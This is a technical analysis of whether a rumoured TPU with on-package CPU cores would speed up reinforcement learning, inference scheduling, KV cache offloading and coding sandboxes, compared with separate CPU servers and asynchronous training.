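bandwidth = data in flight ÷ latency

With a bandwidth of 208 GB/s and a latency of 240 nanoseconds, the CPU cores have about 50 kilobytes of requests in flight at any moment. The GPU has about 1.2 megabytes, because it runs many thousands of threads that can all wait for data at once. A CPU runs few threads and depends more on low latency, which HBM doesn't offer. The MI300A's HBM responds more slowly than ordinary DRAM in a desktop computer with similar Zen 4 cores.

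The CPU and GPU can slow each other down when they use the same memory. In one test, threads on both processors repeatedly increased randomly chosen counters in an array. With about a thousand counters, they often tried to update the same one at once. When the GPU ran 3,328 or more threads, the CPU ran at only 11% to 25% of its normal rate, while the GPU fell to 79% at worst. With about a million counters, collisions were rare and the GPU ran at its normal rate. Programs that exchange data occasionally should therefore have little trouble, but those that constantly update the same few values from both processors could slow the CPU badly.

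Contention for bandwidth seems less serious than contention for capacity. Even at full speed, the MI300A's CPU cores would use only about 6% of the bandwidth the GPU can achieve, but the operating system, the CPU's programs and the model all have to fit into the same 128 GB of HBM. If each sandbox reserved 8 GB, as Amazon's coding sandboxes do, sixteen of them would leave no room for a model. Sharing memory more flexibly would help, but every gigabyte a sandbox uses would still be expensive HBM. An Ironwood TPU, by comparison, has 192 GB of HBM for the model and another 240 GB of cheaper memory in its host.

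### When a slower CPU cancels the benefit of a faster link

A GPU runs a model as a long series of small tasks called kernels, and the CPU has to start each one. If a model needs 1,000 kernels and the CPU takes 10 microseconds to prepare and start each, the model takes at least 10 milliseconds to run, however fast the GPU is. If each kernel keeps the GPU busy for only 4 microseconds, the GPU is idle 60% of the time. With a larger batch, each kernel might take 40 microseconds. The CPU can then start kernels faster than the GPU finishes them, so it no longer limits how fast the model runs.

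Vellaisamy and colleagues tested this on Grace Hopper and two PCIe systems. One had an Nvidia H100, the same GPU generation as in Grace Hopper, and two Intel Xeon processors. The other had an older Nvidia A100 and an AMD EPYC. The table shows how Grace Hopper compared in the time it took to process inputs of 512 tokens:

| Model and batch size | Compared with Intel and H100 | Compared with AMD and A100 |
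|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1 input | 2.8 times as long | 1.9 times as long |
| BERT, 8 inputs | 1.7 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| BERT, 64 inputs | 1.6 times as fast | 2.4 times as fast |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 16 inputs | 1.9 times as fast | 2.7 times as fast |

With small batches of BERT, an older and very small language model, Grace Hopper was the slowest of the three systems despite its much faster link. Vellaisamy and colleagues attribute this mainly to slow single-core performance on the Grace CPU, and say less mature software may also have contributed. Grace Hopper took about 400 to 500 nanoseconds longer than the PCIe systems to start an empty kernel.

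The gains with large batches don't prove that the link helped either. Grace Hopper's GPU has faster HBM than the H100 in the Intel system, and Vellaisamy and colleagues suggest that the faster memory let it handle larger batches before the GPU became the bottleneck. The experiment changed the CPU, the link and the GPU's memory together, so it can't separate their effects.

The results may also overstate how much the CPU matters in today's systems. The largest model had only 1.24 billion weights, and the CPU started each kernel separately, whereas software can combine many kernels into one launch. TPUs run programs compiled in advance, so their hosts probably have fewer tasks to start. Still, the measurements are clear evidence that a fast link can't make up for a slow core when the accelerator is waiting for the CPU to finish its own work.

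Wong and Patel describe a weakness in Grace's cores, which use Arm's Neoverse V2 design. The circuits that predict branches can track code in up to 32 regions of memory, each 2 MB. Performance drops sharply when a program uses more than 24 regions, and above 32, the core discards all its branch records and has to rebuild them. According to Nvidia's tuning guide, large applications can run up to 50% faster if programmers keep related code closer together. Wong and Patel blame this weakness for slowing AI work on the systems that combine Grace with Blackwell, the GPU generation after Hopper.

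Google's first Axion processors also use Neoverse V2, so they may have the same weakness. This is a practical concern for sandboxes because compilers and test suites can contain a lot of code. For Vera, Nvidia replaced Arm's core with its own design and claims twice the performance of Grace. Nvidia also improved the link but kept the CPU in a separate package.

### What is unknown about the reported TPU

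Nobody has published a specification for a TPU with CPU cores in its package, and at least four basic facts about the design are missing. Existing hardware can still show the range of possible designs. tbreak describes a design it calls hypothetical, with TPU chiplets, AMD CPU chiplets and HBM in one package, much like an MI300A.

Google could choose AMD's x86 cores, Arm cores like those in Axion, or small, efficient cores that only direct the TPU. The small cores would be a poor choice for compiling code and running tests.

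The number of cores is just as uncertain. The MI300A's 24 cores run 48 threads, slightly fewer than the 56 threads that each Ironwood TPU already has in its separate host. Copying the MI300A's layout would therefore bring the CPU closer without adding CPU capacity, unless Google also kept the separate host. Newer chiplets have more cores, and one of AMD's designs for 2026 has 12 instead of 8, according to Wong and Patel. Using more CPU chiplets would also add cores, but it would leave less room for the TPU's own chiplets.

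It is also unknown whether the CPU and TPU would share memory. If they shared the HBM, they could exchange data without copying it, but sandboxes would compete with the model for space. Google could instead attach separate, cheaper memory to the CPU cores, as Nvidia does with Grace. That would provide more capacity, but the package would need more external connections.

Putting the CPU and TPU chiplets in the same package guarantees only that the wires between them are short. Google might stack the chiplets with SoIC, place them side by side on an interposer, or use a simpler connection through the package's base material. The link might also not be coherent, in which case software would still have to copy data or manage the caches itself.

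## Which reinforcement-learning steps would a closer CPU speed up?

CPU cores in the TPU's package could shorten a training step by doing the CPU's work faster or by exchanging data with the TPU faster. A simple model keeps these effects apart. It assumes that nothing overlaps, so the accelerator is idle while the CPU works, and both are idle while data crosses the link:

step time = accelerator time + CPU time ÷ k + link time ÷ m

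Here k is the gain in CPU capacity and m is the gain in link speed, and both are 1 for today's hardware. Suppose a step takes 10 seconds, with 6 on the accelerator, 3 on the CPU and 1 on the link. Doubling the CPU capacity (k = 2) cuts the step to 8.5 seconds. Making the link ten times as fast (m = 10) cuts it to 9.1 seconds, and even an instantaneous link would only cut it to 9.

Link time depends on both the delay and the bandwidth:

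link time = number of exchanges × delay + data ÷ bandwidth

For short messages, the delay is nearly all that counts. For large transfers, it is the bandwidth.

Integration can change both k and m, and the SemiAnalysis passage in Tom's Hardware has no figures to separate the two changes. Customers who want on-package cores may mainly want more CPU capacity. k could fall below 1 if the package only had room for fewer or slower cores than a separate host has. The illustrations below use round numbers and figures from existing hardware, so they aren't predictions for the reported chip.

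### Illustration (a): a coding agent runs a command

Suppose a coding agent generates text for 10 seconds and then runs a command for 0.28 seconds, the average that Peng and colleagues measured for Orchard. The link between accelerator and CPU adds 10 microseconds. If putting the CPU in the same package cut this to 1 microsecond, the turn would be 9 microseconds shorter, or about one part in a million. Over a rollout of 47.5 turns, this would save about 0.4 milliseconds.

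CPU capacity matters far more than the faster link. A CPU that ran the command twice as fast would save 0.14 seconds, or 1.4% of the turn. If the on-package cores were 10% slower than those in a separate server, the command would take 0.03 seconds longer, which is more than 3,000 times what the faster link saves.

The faster link would save even 1% of this turn only if the agent and its sandbox needed more than 11,000 exchanges per command, and they normally need one. Nvidia sells CPUs with a much faster link to its GPUs than PCIe, but it also describes RL for software development as accelerators generating code and clusters of CPUs building, running and testing it.

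### Illustration (b): a fast simulator

The link matters more when each step is very short. Suppose a small neural network takes 200 microseconds to choose a robot's next movement, and a simulator on the CPU takes 100 microseconds to work out the result. A round trip between them takes 20 microseconds, so the whole step takes 320 microseconds. Cutting the round trip to 2 microseconds would shorten the step to 302 microseconds, saving about 6%. Doubling the simulator's speed would save 50 microseconds, or 16%.

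This example has one simulated robot, but RL systems usually run many at once and send their data in batches. Suppose 128 simulations share 32 CPU cores, so each core runs four in turn, at 100 microseconds each. If the network then takes 300 microseconds to process all 128 robots together, and the whole batch needs one 20-microsecond round trip, the step takes 720 microseconds. The faster link saves only 2.5% of that.

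Overlap can remove even that. If the software divides the simulations into two groups, the accelerator can choose actions for one group while the CPU simulates the other. In the ideal case, the formula becomes:

step time = the larger of accelerator time and (CPU time ÷ k + link time ÷ m)

With the original figures for (b), the accelerator needs 200 microseconds and the CPU and link together need 120, so the accelerator is always busy and each group finishes a step's work every 200 microseconds. A faster link cuts the 120 to 102, but the step still takes 200. If the simulator were slower than the network, the link delay would add to the step time again. A third group could hide that delay, because the CPU could simulate one group while another group's data was in transit.

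### What DeepMind's Podracer systems showed

Google's AI lab DeepMind faced this problem years before the reported chip. Hessel, Kroiss and colleagues (2021), in *Podracer architectures for scalable Reinforcement Learning*, described two DeepMind systems for RL on TPUs. At the time, one host CPU managed four TPU chips, each with two cores.

One system, Sebulba, was for environments that could run only on a CPU, such as Atari video games. It worked in this order:

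1. The host CPU advanced a whole batch of games by one step, using many threads in parallel.
2. The host sent the resulting observations to a TPU core reserved for acting, which chose the next move for every game in the batch.
3. While the CPU carried out those moves, the same TPU core chose moves for another batch.
4. After a fixed number of steps, the acting cores sent their records of play to the TPU cores reserved for learning, which updated the model.

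Larger batches made Sebulba much faster. It reached 200,000 frames per second on eight TPU cores with 128 games per batch instead of 32. That is one frame every 5 microseconds, so a system that sent frames one by one and waited 20 microseconds for each reply could not have kept up. Batches of 128 need only about 1,560 exchanges per second, which at 20 microseconds each would take about 3% of the time, even without overlap.

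Sebulba showed that a separate host could keep TPUs supplied with data from a fast simulator. But DeepMind also designed it to keep large transfers off the CPU link. The records of play and the updated weights went directly from one TPU core to another, because the link between cores was much faster than the link to the host. Hessel and colleagues didn't test a faster CPU link, so their results don't show how much it would have helped.

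DeepMind's other system, Anakin, did not use the link to the host CPU during training. Its environments were written in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, and a compiler combined the environment, model and training update into one TPU program. The CPU only had to start that program. On simple grid worlds with small networks, Anakin ran 5 million steps per second on eight TPU cores.

That is 25 times Sebulba's frame rate, but the difference doesn't measure how much the link slows Sebulba down, because a grid world is much simpler than an Atari game and Anakin also avoided the overhead of running Python between steps. Anakin's results do show that a tiny environment can run best on the accelerator itself. A coding sandbox can't run there because it needs a CPU. Hessel and colleagues also listed the MuJoCo physics simulator among the environments that needed a CPU, but MuJoCo now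 has a version for accelerators, so fewer simulators depend on the link today.

DeepMind's systems had many CPU cores too. *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2020) describes a Sebulba machine with 56 CPU cores and eight TPU cores, of which two TPU cores were for acting and six for learning. In *CoBERL* (2021), the host had to store agent states so large that it could not also run the environments. The researchers moved the environments to 64 separate CPU servers, which ran 1,024 episodes at once and received the agents' actions over the network. *CoBERL* does not compare this setup with local environments, so the network may have slowed training somewhat, but the researchers accepted a much longer distance between CPU and TPU to get more CPU capacity and memory.

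### The CPU's work between tokens

The host CPU does scheduling work after every token or every few tokens, including checking for finished replies and assigning memory for KV caches, so the link delay recurs far more often in this step. If the 10-second reply in (a) has 500 tokens, saving 9 microseconds per token shortens it by 4.5 milliseconds, or 0.045%.

The scheduling work can take much longer than the signal. *Blink* (Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which CPU scheduling accounted for up to half the total time on fast accelerators. Its system moves the scheduler onto the GPU and lets a programmable network card handle incoming requests, which raised the token generation rate by up to 2.1 times over existing software. Handing control to the CPU after every token can therefore add a lot of time, but *Blink* removed both the CPU's work and the link, so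 the gain can't be attributed to distance.

The CPU and GPU can overlap their work here too. Nvidia's *Overlap Scheduler*, a guide to its inference software, describes how the GPU starts the next token before the CPU has finished checking the last one. If the last token ended the reply, the GPU has done one unnecessary step. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the inference software SGLang, found no idle GPU time across five consecutive batches with a similar scheduler. The new version of SGLang was 1.1 times as fast as the previous one.

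LMSYS's *SGLang-Jax* (2025) describes a version of the software for TPUs. With the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model, overlapping the CPU's work with the TPU's cut one gap between batches from about 12 milliseconds to 38 microseconds and another from about 7 milliseconds to 24 microseconds. These TPUs had ordinary separate hosts. A closer CPU could at most remove the remaining microseconds, and 24 microseconds would be about 0.5% of a 5-millisecond round.

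When scheduling takes longer than running the model, the TPU has to wait for the CPU even though their work overlaps. *Speed Up Scheduler Thread Performance* (2025), a developers' request on SGLang-Jax's project page, describes this happening with the smaller Qwen3-8B. With 16 simultaneous conversations, scheduling took 5.5 milliseconds per round and the model took 5, so the TPU waited about half a millisecond. A signal that arrived 9 microseconds sooner would barely shorten that wait, but a CPU that did the scheduling 10% faster would remove it, as would more efficient code.

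Converting text into tokens can also delay the start of a turn, especially in long conversations. Serving software typically converts the entire conversation again, while the accelerator has to process only the new text. Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* by adding 256 tokens to conversations of up to 102,400 tokens. Converting the text took up to about 80% of the wait for the first new token. The tokens for the longest conversation total only about 400 kilobytes, which cross a PCIe Gen5 link in less than 10 microseconds.

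In a separate test on busy servers, Chung and colleagues found that extra CPU cores made the first token arrive 1.47 to 7.11 times as fast. That gain applies to k, not m. The baseline was also very low, with only one more CPU core than GPUs. The larger configurations had two, four or eight cores per GPU, and Ironwood's hosts already have 56 threads per TPU.

Those threads may be less useful for scheduling if they also run sandboxes. Siavashi and colleagues ran a file-compression program on the same server as a language model, and the model's output fell from 7,475 to 1,961 tokens per second. The compression program competed with the scheduler for CPU time and cache. In another test, they reserved six cores for the model's software, but output still fell by 16%. A compiler or test suite could have a similar effect on a TPU if it ran on the cores that direct it. Bringing sandboxes closer could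 therefore slow the token-by-token work that most needs a nearby CPU.

### Illustration (c): moving a KV cache

Large transfers depend on bandwidth, so a faster link shortens them. Moving 100 GB of KV cache from the accelerator to CPU memory takes about 1.6 seconds at 64 GB/s, the speed of Ironwood's PCIe link. At 450 GB/s, the one-way speed of Nvidia's link between Grace and Hopper, it takes 0.22 seconds.

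A cache of this size is realistic. Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *TripleKV*, calculate that a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model needs 96 KiB of cache for each token. An agent with a conversation of 50,000 tokens therefore has about 4.9 GB of cache, and twenty such agents have about 100 GB. The table shows how long several transfers would take at the two speeds:

| Transfer | At 64 GB/s | At 450 GB/s |
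|---|---|---|
| Cache of one agent with 50,000 tokens (4.9 GB) | 0.077 s | 0.011 s |
| Cache of one agent with 100,000 tokens (9.8 GB), out and back | 0.31 s | 0.04 s |
| Caches of twenty agents with 50,000 tokens each (100 GB) | 1.6 s | 0.22 s |
| Weights of a 35-billion-weight model (70 GB) | 1.1 s | 0.16 s |

The 450 GB/s link joins two separate packages, so a faster transfer doesn't require putting the CPU in the TPU's package.

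### Parking a cache during a tool call

While an agent waits for a test suite, its unused KV cache takes up HBM. The serving software can delete the cache and recompute it later, keep it in HBM, or move it to CPU memory and reload it when the tests finish. For long conversations, reloading is usually much faster than recomputing.

Jaiswal and colleagues ran 20 agents on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and the agents' caches grew to 127 GiB, although the GPU had only about 32 GiB to spare. With ordinary software, up to half the agents were waiting for their caches at any one time. Most of this delay came from solid-state drives, which held the caches that didn't fit in CPU memory. Reading 5 GiB from a drive took 1 to 2.5 seconds, many times longer than sending it over PCIe.

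A faster link helps most when a long cache must be loaded before a short calculation. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives the example of a 32-token question about a 65,000-token document. With a 405-billion-weight model, loading the 33 GB cache over PCIe takes 500 milliseconds, while processing the question takes 12.8 milliseconds. A link seven times as fast would cut the total from 513 to 84 milliseconds, but these figures cover only the wait before the first new token. If the model then spent 5 seconds writing its answer, the faster link would shorten the whole turn by about 8%.

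Even this saving applies only if the accelerator has nothing else to do. If other agents are ready, it can generate their text while the cache loads, so the reload delays one agent without idling the accelerator, provided the link can keep up. If twenty agents each have 4.9 GB of cache and each return from a tool every 10 seconds, the link has to carry about 10 GB/s towards the accelerator, or 15% of what PCIe Gen5 allows. About 130 such agents per accelerator would fill the link.

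Traffic from the accelerator to the CPU can be much lighter. The software that Jaiswal and colleagues used copies new parts of the cache to CPU memory as soon as the accelerator computes them. Each turn adds only about 1,000 to 2,500 tokens, or at most 0.25 GB. When the software needs the HBM, it can delete the accelerator's copy without waiting for a large transfer.

A faster link would also make it worthwhile to park caches during shorter tool calls. In recordings of developers using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, half the conversations had more than roughly 100,000 tokens (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Idleness is Relative*). With the cache size above, moving the cache for a 100,000-token conversation out and back takes 0.31 seconds over PCIe and 0.04 seconds over the faster link. The faster link would therefore allow parking during tool calls that last between 0.04 and 0.31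 seconds, which are too short for PCIe.

But these calls add little to the waiting time in the recordings. Depending on the data set, 44% to 72% of gaps between model calls were shorter than 2 seconds, but longer gaps accounted for 99% of the waiting time. PCIe is already fast enough for the long gaps, when parking frees HBM for the longest time. The recordings include waits for human replies, which RL doesn't have, so short gaps probably make up a larger share of waiting time in training.

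The size of the CPU memory can matter more than the speed of the link. *EfficientAgent* (2026) replayed coding tasks on eight GPUs and changed only the amount of CPU memory available for caches. Quadrupling that memory cut total run time by 39%. With just 5 GiB per GPU, agents queued behind one another for so long that the typical gap between two turns of the same agent grew to 9 seconds, 14 times as long as the agent itself needed between calls.

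This is a problem for a design with one shared memory, like AMD's MI300A, because moving a cache within that memory frees no HBM. To benefit from (c), Google would have to connect extra memory to the on-package CPU cores or keep a separate host with its own memory.

Google has also been increasing the TPU's own memory. The TPU 8i has 288 GB of HBM, up from 192 GB on Ironwood. The extra 96 GB would hold the caches of about 19 agents with 50,000 tokens each, without transfers. Gupta and Mugazambi also point to the 8i's 384 MB of on-chip memory, which can hold part of a cache closer to the arithmetic circuits, but at 96 KiB per token it has room for only about 4,000 tokens.

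Software accounts for part of the transfer time. *LMCache* (2025) reports that the basic version of vLLM, another widely used inference program, moved caches in pieces of 16 tokens and one model layer at a time, which left much of the link's bandwidth unused. The Qwen3 model above has 48 layers, so each piece is only 32 KiB and crosses a 64 GB/s link in half a microsecond. If starting each transfer takes longer than that, a faster link can't help much, but larger pieces can. TPU customers may not benefit from either yet, because *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, September 2026) still listed moving KV caches out of HBM as future work for the TPU software that Google offers to outside customers.

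### Distributing new weights

After each update, the accelerators that generate rollouts need the new weights, which total 70 GB for Orchard's 35-billion-weight model. If the weights went through a host's memory and over a single PCIe link, that link would add 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.16 seconds at 450 GB/s. The asynchronous training steps that Luo and colleagues measured averaged 572 seconds, so saving just under a second would shorten such a step by less than 0.2%.

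In practice the saving should be even smaller, because large models are usually divided among several accelerators, each of which receives only its own part. With 16 TPUs, each receives 4.4 GB over its own PCIe link, which takes 0.07 seconds.

The weights also don't have to go through the CPU. Sebulba sent them directly between TPU cores in 2021, and Google's TPU 8t can exchange data with the network without using the host's memory. If the weights come from another part of the data center, the network is likely to be the slowest stage. At Ironwood's 12.5 GB/s per TPU, receiving 4.4 GB takes 0.35 seconds. Even if the data passed through the host, software could forward the first pieces to the TPU while later ones were still arriving, so a faster CPU link would save very little time.

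### When batching and overlap don't hide the delay

Batching and overlap only work if the accelerator has other rollouts to process. At the end of a synchronous batch, only one slow rollout may be left. Its link delays then add directly to the training time, but they are still small for a coding agent. If the last rollout generates 20,000 tokens in 400 seconds, saving 9 microseconds per token shortens the rollout by 0.18 seconds.

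Simulators can gain more from a closer CPU because larger batches have a drawback. Hessel and colleagues warn that carelessly increasing the batch size can make an agent need much more experience to learn the same skill. When they wanted to use data efficiently, they kept the TPUs busy with larger networks instead. This also makes the link less important, since the accelerator spends longer on each step. The faster link in (b) would therefore help most when a small network has to learn from few simulations at a time and the simulator can't run on the TPU.

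Diffusion language models, a newer type, also depend more on the CPU. They start with a block of hidden tokens and fill them in over several passes, and the CPU checks the block between passes. *Serving Masked Diffusion LLMs* (2026) found that when serving one request at a time, the CPU's control work took 76% of the time and the GPU's calculations took 24%. The researchers expect such models to benefit greatly from hardware that connects the CPU and GPU with a fast, low-delay link, such as Nvidia's GH200.

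They didn't test this, however, and the 76% includes both the CPU's own work and any delay on the link. Suppose a request takes 100 milliseconds, with 76 attributed to the CPU, and 10 of those 76 are actually link delay. A link ten times as fast would save 9 milliseconds. Processing eight requests together would save much more, because the CPU does its control work once per pass for the whole batch. If the GPU still needed 24 milliseconds for each request, the average time per request would fall to about 34 milliseconds.

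The GH200 might not be faster for a single request. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that on conventional language models, the CPU still limited it at batch sizes up to four times as large as on systems with PCIe, mainly because its Grace cores are slower. In the diffusion example, a CPU that took 20% longer to do its 66 milliseconds of work would add 13 milliseconds, more than the faster link saved.

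## Could separate CPU servers or better software do the job instead?

In the examples so far, most of the possible savings come from more CPU capacity or from overlapping the CPU's work with the accelerator's. Neither requires CPU cores in the TPU's package. Google could instead add separate CPU servers, use asynchronous RL, or run simulators on the accelerator.

### Separate CPU clusters

Microsoft's Fairwater data centers for OpenAI show how large a separate CPU cluster can be. According to Wong and Patel, a 48-megawatt building for CPUs and storage supports a 295-megawatt GPU cluster, a ratio of about one to six. They estimate that such a site needs tens of thousands of CPUs. Storage uses some of the 48 megawatts, and some of the CPUs manage data unrelated to RL, so the share for sandboxes is unknown.

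Wong and Patel, whose firm is the source of the Google-AMD rumour, wrote in February 2026 that RL needs large CPU clusters "located close to the main GPU clusters". That means close enough to connect over a fast network, which doesn't require the processors to share a package.

Google sells GKE Agent Sandbox, a service for running sandboxes on separate servers, as part of Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), its managed version of Kubernetes. In *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, Royal and Hockin (2026) say the service can allocate 300 sandboxes per second in each cluster, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds. At that rate, allocating the 32,000 sandboxes that one DeepSeek job may request would take a little under two minutes, or less if Google spread them over several clusters.

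Google's 200 milliseconds is the time to claim a sandbox from a warm pool of sandboxes started in advance, so it isn't directly comparable to the 4 to 17 seconds Amazon needed to create one. A warm pool works best when many rollouts can use the same image. Coding tasks often need their own images, so the trainer would have to specify which ones the service should prepare. It can usually do this because it chooses the tasks.

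GKE Agent Sandbox can also save an idle sandbox to storage and resume it "in seconds". That is too slow for most pauses between commands, because the model may take only ten seconds to reply. Royal and Hockin also introduced Agent Substrate, an open-source project meant to move agents on and off running servers quickly enough for tool calls that last less than a second, but they gave no measurements for it.

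Google also offers software for separate servers to reduce the time accelerators spend waiting during RL. Bradstock and Singh (2026) wrote in *What's new in GKE at Next '26* that generating rollouts, calculating rewards and updating the model one after another can leave TPUs and GPUs idle. Their remedies, both in preview in April, were a scheduler that reduces the effect of slow rollouts and a sandbox service that starts in milliseconds. They didn't say how much idle time either one removes.

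Nvidia's product range is stronger evidence that RL can use distant CPUs. Nvidia already connects its Vera CPU to GPUs with a link much faster than PCIe, yet it also sells racks that contain only Vera CPUs and connect to GPU systems over Ethernet. Nvidia lists 256 CPUs and 22,528 cores per rack, enough for more than 22,500 environments at one core each. The recommended 200 TB of memory provides almost 9 GB per core, slightly more than the 8 GB Amazon reserves for a coding sandbox.

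The first Vera CPU systems went to Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle and SpaceXAI. Anthropic is also one of the largest TPU customers, though Nvidia doesn't say how Anthropic uses the Vera systems. AMD has a similar product, the Helion rack, which holds up to 144 Venice processors with nearly 74,000 threads in total, according to Kovar (2026) in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*.

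### Asynchronous RL

Asynchronous RL avoids waiting for the slowest rollout in a batch. Some accelerators update the model while others keep generating rollouts with slightly older weights. If one sandbox takes a minute longer than expected, its rollout is late, but the accelerators can work on others.

Gao and colleagues measured the gain while training a 32-billion-weight model. Their baseline was a synchronous system that already ran environments and reward calculations independently. When they let the trainer use rollouts from the previous step, the average step was 1.52 times as fast on the same number of GPUs.

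Other comparisons showed larger gains. Luo and colleagues made their training steps about twice as fast. *COPC* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.7 times over a synchronous version of PPO, another common RL method. *Relax* (2026) cites a speed-up of up to 2.77 times for a system called AReaL. These figures come from different models, tasks and baselines, so they don't show which system is best.

The disadvantage is that the model learns from rollouts made by an older version of itself. Suppose the old version wrote a particular token with a probability of 20%, while the current version would write it with a probability of 30%. The trainer can account for the difference with a ratio:

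ratio = probability under the current model ÷ probability under the model that wrote the token

Here the ratio is 1.5. GRPO, the method Amazon and Microsoft use, limits the effect of large ratios. A token in a successful rollout stops influencing the update once its ratio passes a set limit, commonly 1.2. This keeps old rollouts from changing the model too much, but the model also learns less from them.

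If the rollouts are too old, training can fail altogether. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* with models of 1 to 8 billion weights. They varied how many updates passed before the generating model received new weights (S), and how much each update changed the model (the learning rate). In the two smaller models, the highest learning rate that remained stable fell roughly in proportion to 1/S:

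S × highest stable learning rate ≈ constant

Sending new weights every 16 updates instead of every 8 would therefore require about half the learning rate. If the model then needed twice as many updates, training would take a third longer even if the system ran each update 1.5 times as fast.

A lower learning rate can also hide the problem for a while. In runs that eventually collapsed, halving it roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse, so a run with rising rewards may still be unstable. Song and colleagues used plain GRPO without extra corrections for old rollouts, so their results show the risk of omitting them.

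Software corrections can recover most of the accuracy lost by training on old rollouts. *GAC* (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model on rollouts 16 steps old. With the paper's correction, the model averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training. Other correction methods scored 4 to 5 points lower. With rollouts 32 steps old, plain GRPO collapsed, but training with the GAC correction remained stable. *COPC* reports that its correction still works at 64 steps.

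Most systems don't need rollouts that are several model versions old. When Gao and colleagues let rollouts lag by up to six versions, steps ran at most 1.22 times as fast as with a lag of one. Even with a lag of two, the model reached its target score slightly later. A lag of one therefore provides most of the speed while the model still learns from fairly recent rollouts.

CPU speed still matters in asynchronous RL. Some systems discard rollouts that are too old, and *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that this may remove harder problems in particular, because they take longer to solve. A CPU that ran tests faster would let more of these rollouts finish in time.

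Overlap also can't make up for a lack of CPU capacity. If the trainer can use 128 rollouts every five minutes but the CPUs can finish only 100, the trainer will have to wait no matter how the software schedules the work. Fixing this requires more or faster CPU cores, which can be in separate servers.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that most large-scale RL for language models is still synchronous. Google doesn't publish how it trains Gemini, so it is unknown how much of the gain from asynchronous RL it already has.

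### Simulators that run on the accelerator

A simulator that runs on the accelerator doesn't need a CPU at each step, as DeepMind's Anakin showed for simple games. This is now practical for many robot simulations. According to Google Cloud's *AI Hypercomputer* page, MuJoCo-Warp, a GPU version of the MuJoCo physics simulator, is up to 100 times as fast as the standard version. This speedup depends on simulating many robots at once, because simulating one robot can't keep thousands of arithmetic circuits busy.

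The same page reports that the advertising company WPP used Nvidia's Isaac Sim simulator to cut RL training for a humanoid robot from 24 hours to less than an hour. That would be a speedup of more than 24 times, although the figure in the page's heading is ten. Google doesn't describe the earlier setup, so the example doesn't show how much of the speedup came from moving the simulation off the CPU.

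Both examples use GPUs, so Google's figure of 100 times doesn't apply to the TPU version of MuJoCo. The simulator also takes accelerator time from the model, which is worthwhile only if the alternative would leave the accelerator idle for longer.

World models could move more environments onto accelerators. A world model is a neural network that predicts what an environment will do next, so it uses the same matrix arithmetic as a language model. Gupta and Mugazambi say Google designed the eighth-generation TPUs to train and run world models such as DeepMind's Genie 3, in which agents can practise.

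Moving environments onto the accelerator wouldn't help much with coding. A neural network can guess whether a test suite will pass, but a wrong guess gives the model a wrong reward. The environments easiest to move, such as fast simulators, are also the ones a closer CPU would otherwise help most.

### What integration would cost

Google can't change the number of CPU cores in a TPU's package after manufacturing it with 24. The right number depends on the task, since checking a short mathematical answer takes far less CPU time than testing a large code repository. It also changes over time. Wong and Patel expect that Nvidia's Rubin GPUs may need more CPU power per watt of GPU power than Fairwater has. Vahdat wrote that Google has to predict demand well ahead because hardware takes much longer to develop than software.

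Gao and colleagues' production run shows why adjustable ratios are useful. They changed the ratio of GPUs generating text to GPUs updating the model and also tuned the cache. Together, these changes made the first 25 steps 1.66 times as fast. The ratio involved only GPUs, but a company with separate CPU servers can adjust its CPU capacity in the same way.

CPU cores take up package area and power that could otherwise go to arithmetic. AMD's MI300A has 24 CPU cores in the space that the GPU-only version uses for a quarter of its compute units. If a TPU lost a quarter of its arithmetic capacity, Google would need about 1,365 chips to match 1,024 unmodified ones. The loss could be smaller for generating text, which often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, because the MI300A kept all eight of its high-bandwidth memory stacks.

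The cores would also heat the package. Vera CPUs use 250 to 450 watts for 88 cores, or about 3 to 5 watts per core. At that rate, 24 cores would add roughly 70 to 120 watts. Separate cores would use similar power, but Google could cool them elsewhere. At the Hot Chips conference, Google said one reason to build separate training and inference chips is that unused circuits take up area and power, according to ServeTheHome. CPU cores for RL would be mostly unused during pre-training.

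Memory in the package is limited. If each of the 24 cores ran one coding sandbox with 8 GB, the sandboxes would take up 192 GB, or two-thirds of the HBM on a TPU 8i. Reserving less memory for each sandbox or attaching ordinary memory to the package would help.

When an RL job ends, a separate Axion server can do other work instead of sitting idle. Wong and Patel say Google is moving services such as Gmail and YouTube to Axion. Cores inside a TPU could in principle also run these services, but they would share memory, cooling and network connections with the TPU's next job.

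Sharing processors can keep them busier and shorten rollouts. Gao and colleagues moved a reward model from four dedicated GPUs to a shared service, which raised its GPU use from 6% to 88%. The four freed GPUs could then generate text, and the average rollout phase fell from 158 to 77 seconds. CPU cores reserved for one TPU could be idle much of the time, because their work arrives in bursts too.

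**Security.** On an integrated chip, unchecked code written by a model could run beside the processor that controls the TPU and close to the memory that holds the model's weights. Google Cloud says Agent Sandbox uses tools such as gVisor to isolate such code at the level of the kernel, the core of the operating system. These tools reduce the risk but can have flaws.

Hardware can leak data too. Wong and Patel describe how the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, disclosed in 2018, let a program read data from another program on the same physical core. Cloud companies responded by turning off the feature that runs two threads per core, which reduced performance by up to 30%. Google could reserve some cores for controlling the TPU and use others for sandboxes, but the two groups might still share caches and memory.

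Google's *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard*, a tutorial for customers, separates the software that manages training from the sandboxes that run untrusted code. Putting the sandboxes on other servers also separates them physically.

### A core count for 1,024 TPUs

Integration might also provide fewer cores than Google's TPU servers already have. Take 1,024 TPU 8i chips, the largest number that can be active in one pod. Google pairs one Axion CPU with every two chips. If each Axion has 72 cores, the total is:

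1,024 ÷ 2 × 72 = 36,864 cores

With 24 cores in each TPU package, as in the MI300A, it would be:

1,024 × 24 = 24,576 cores

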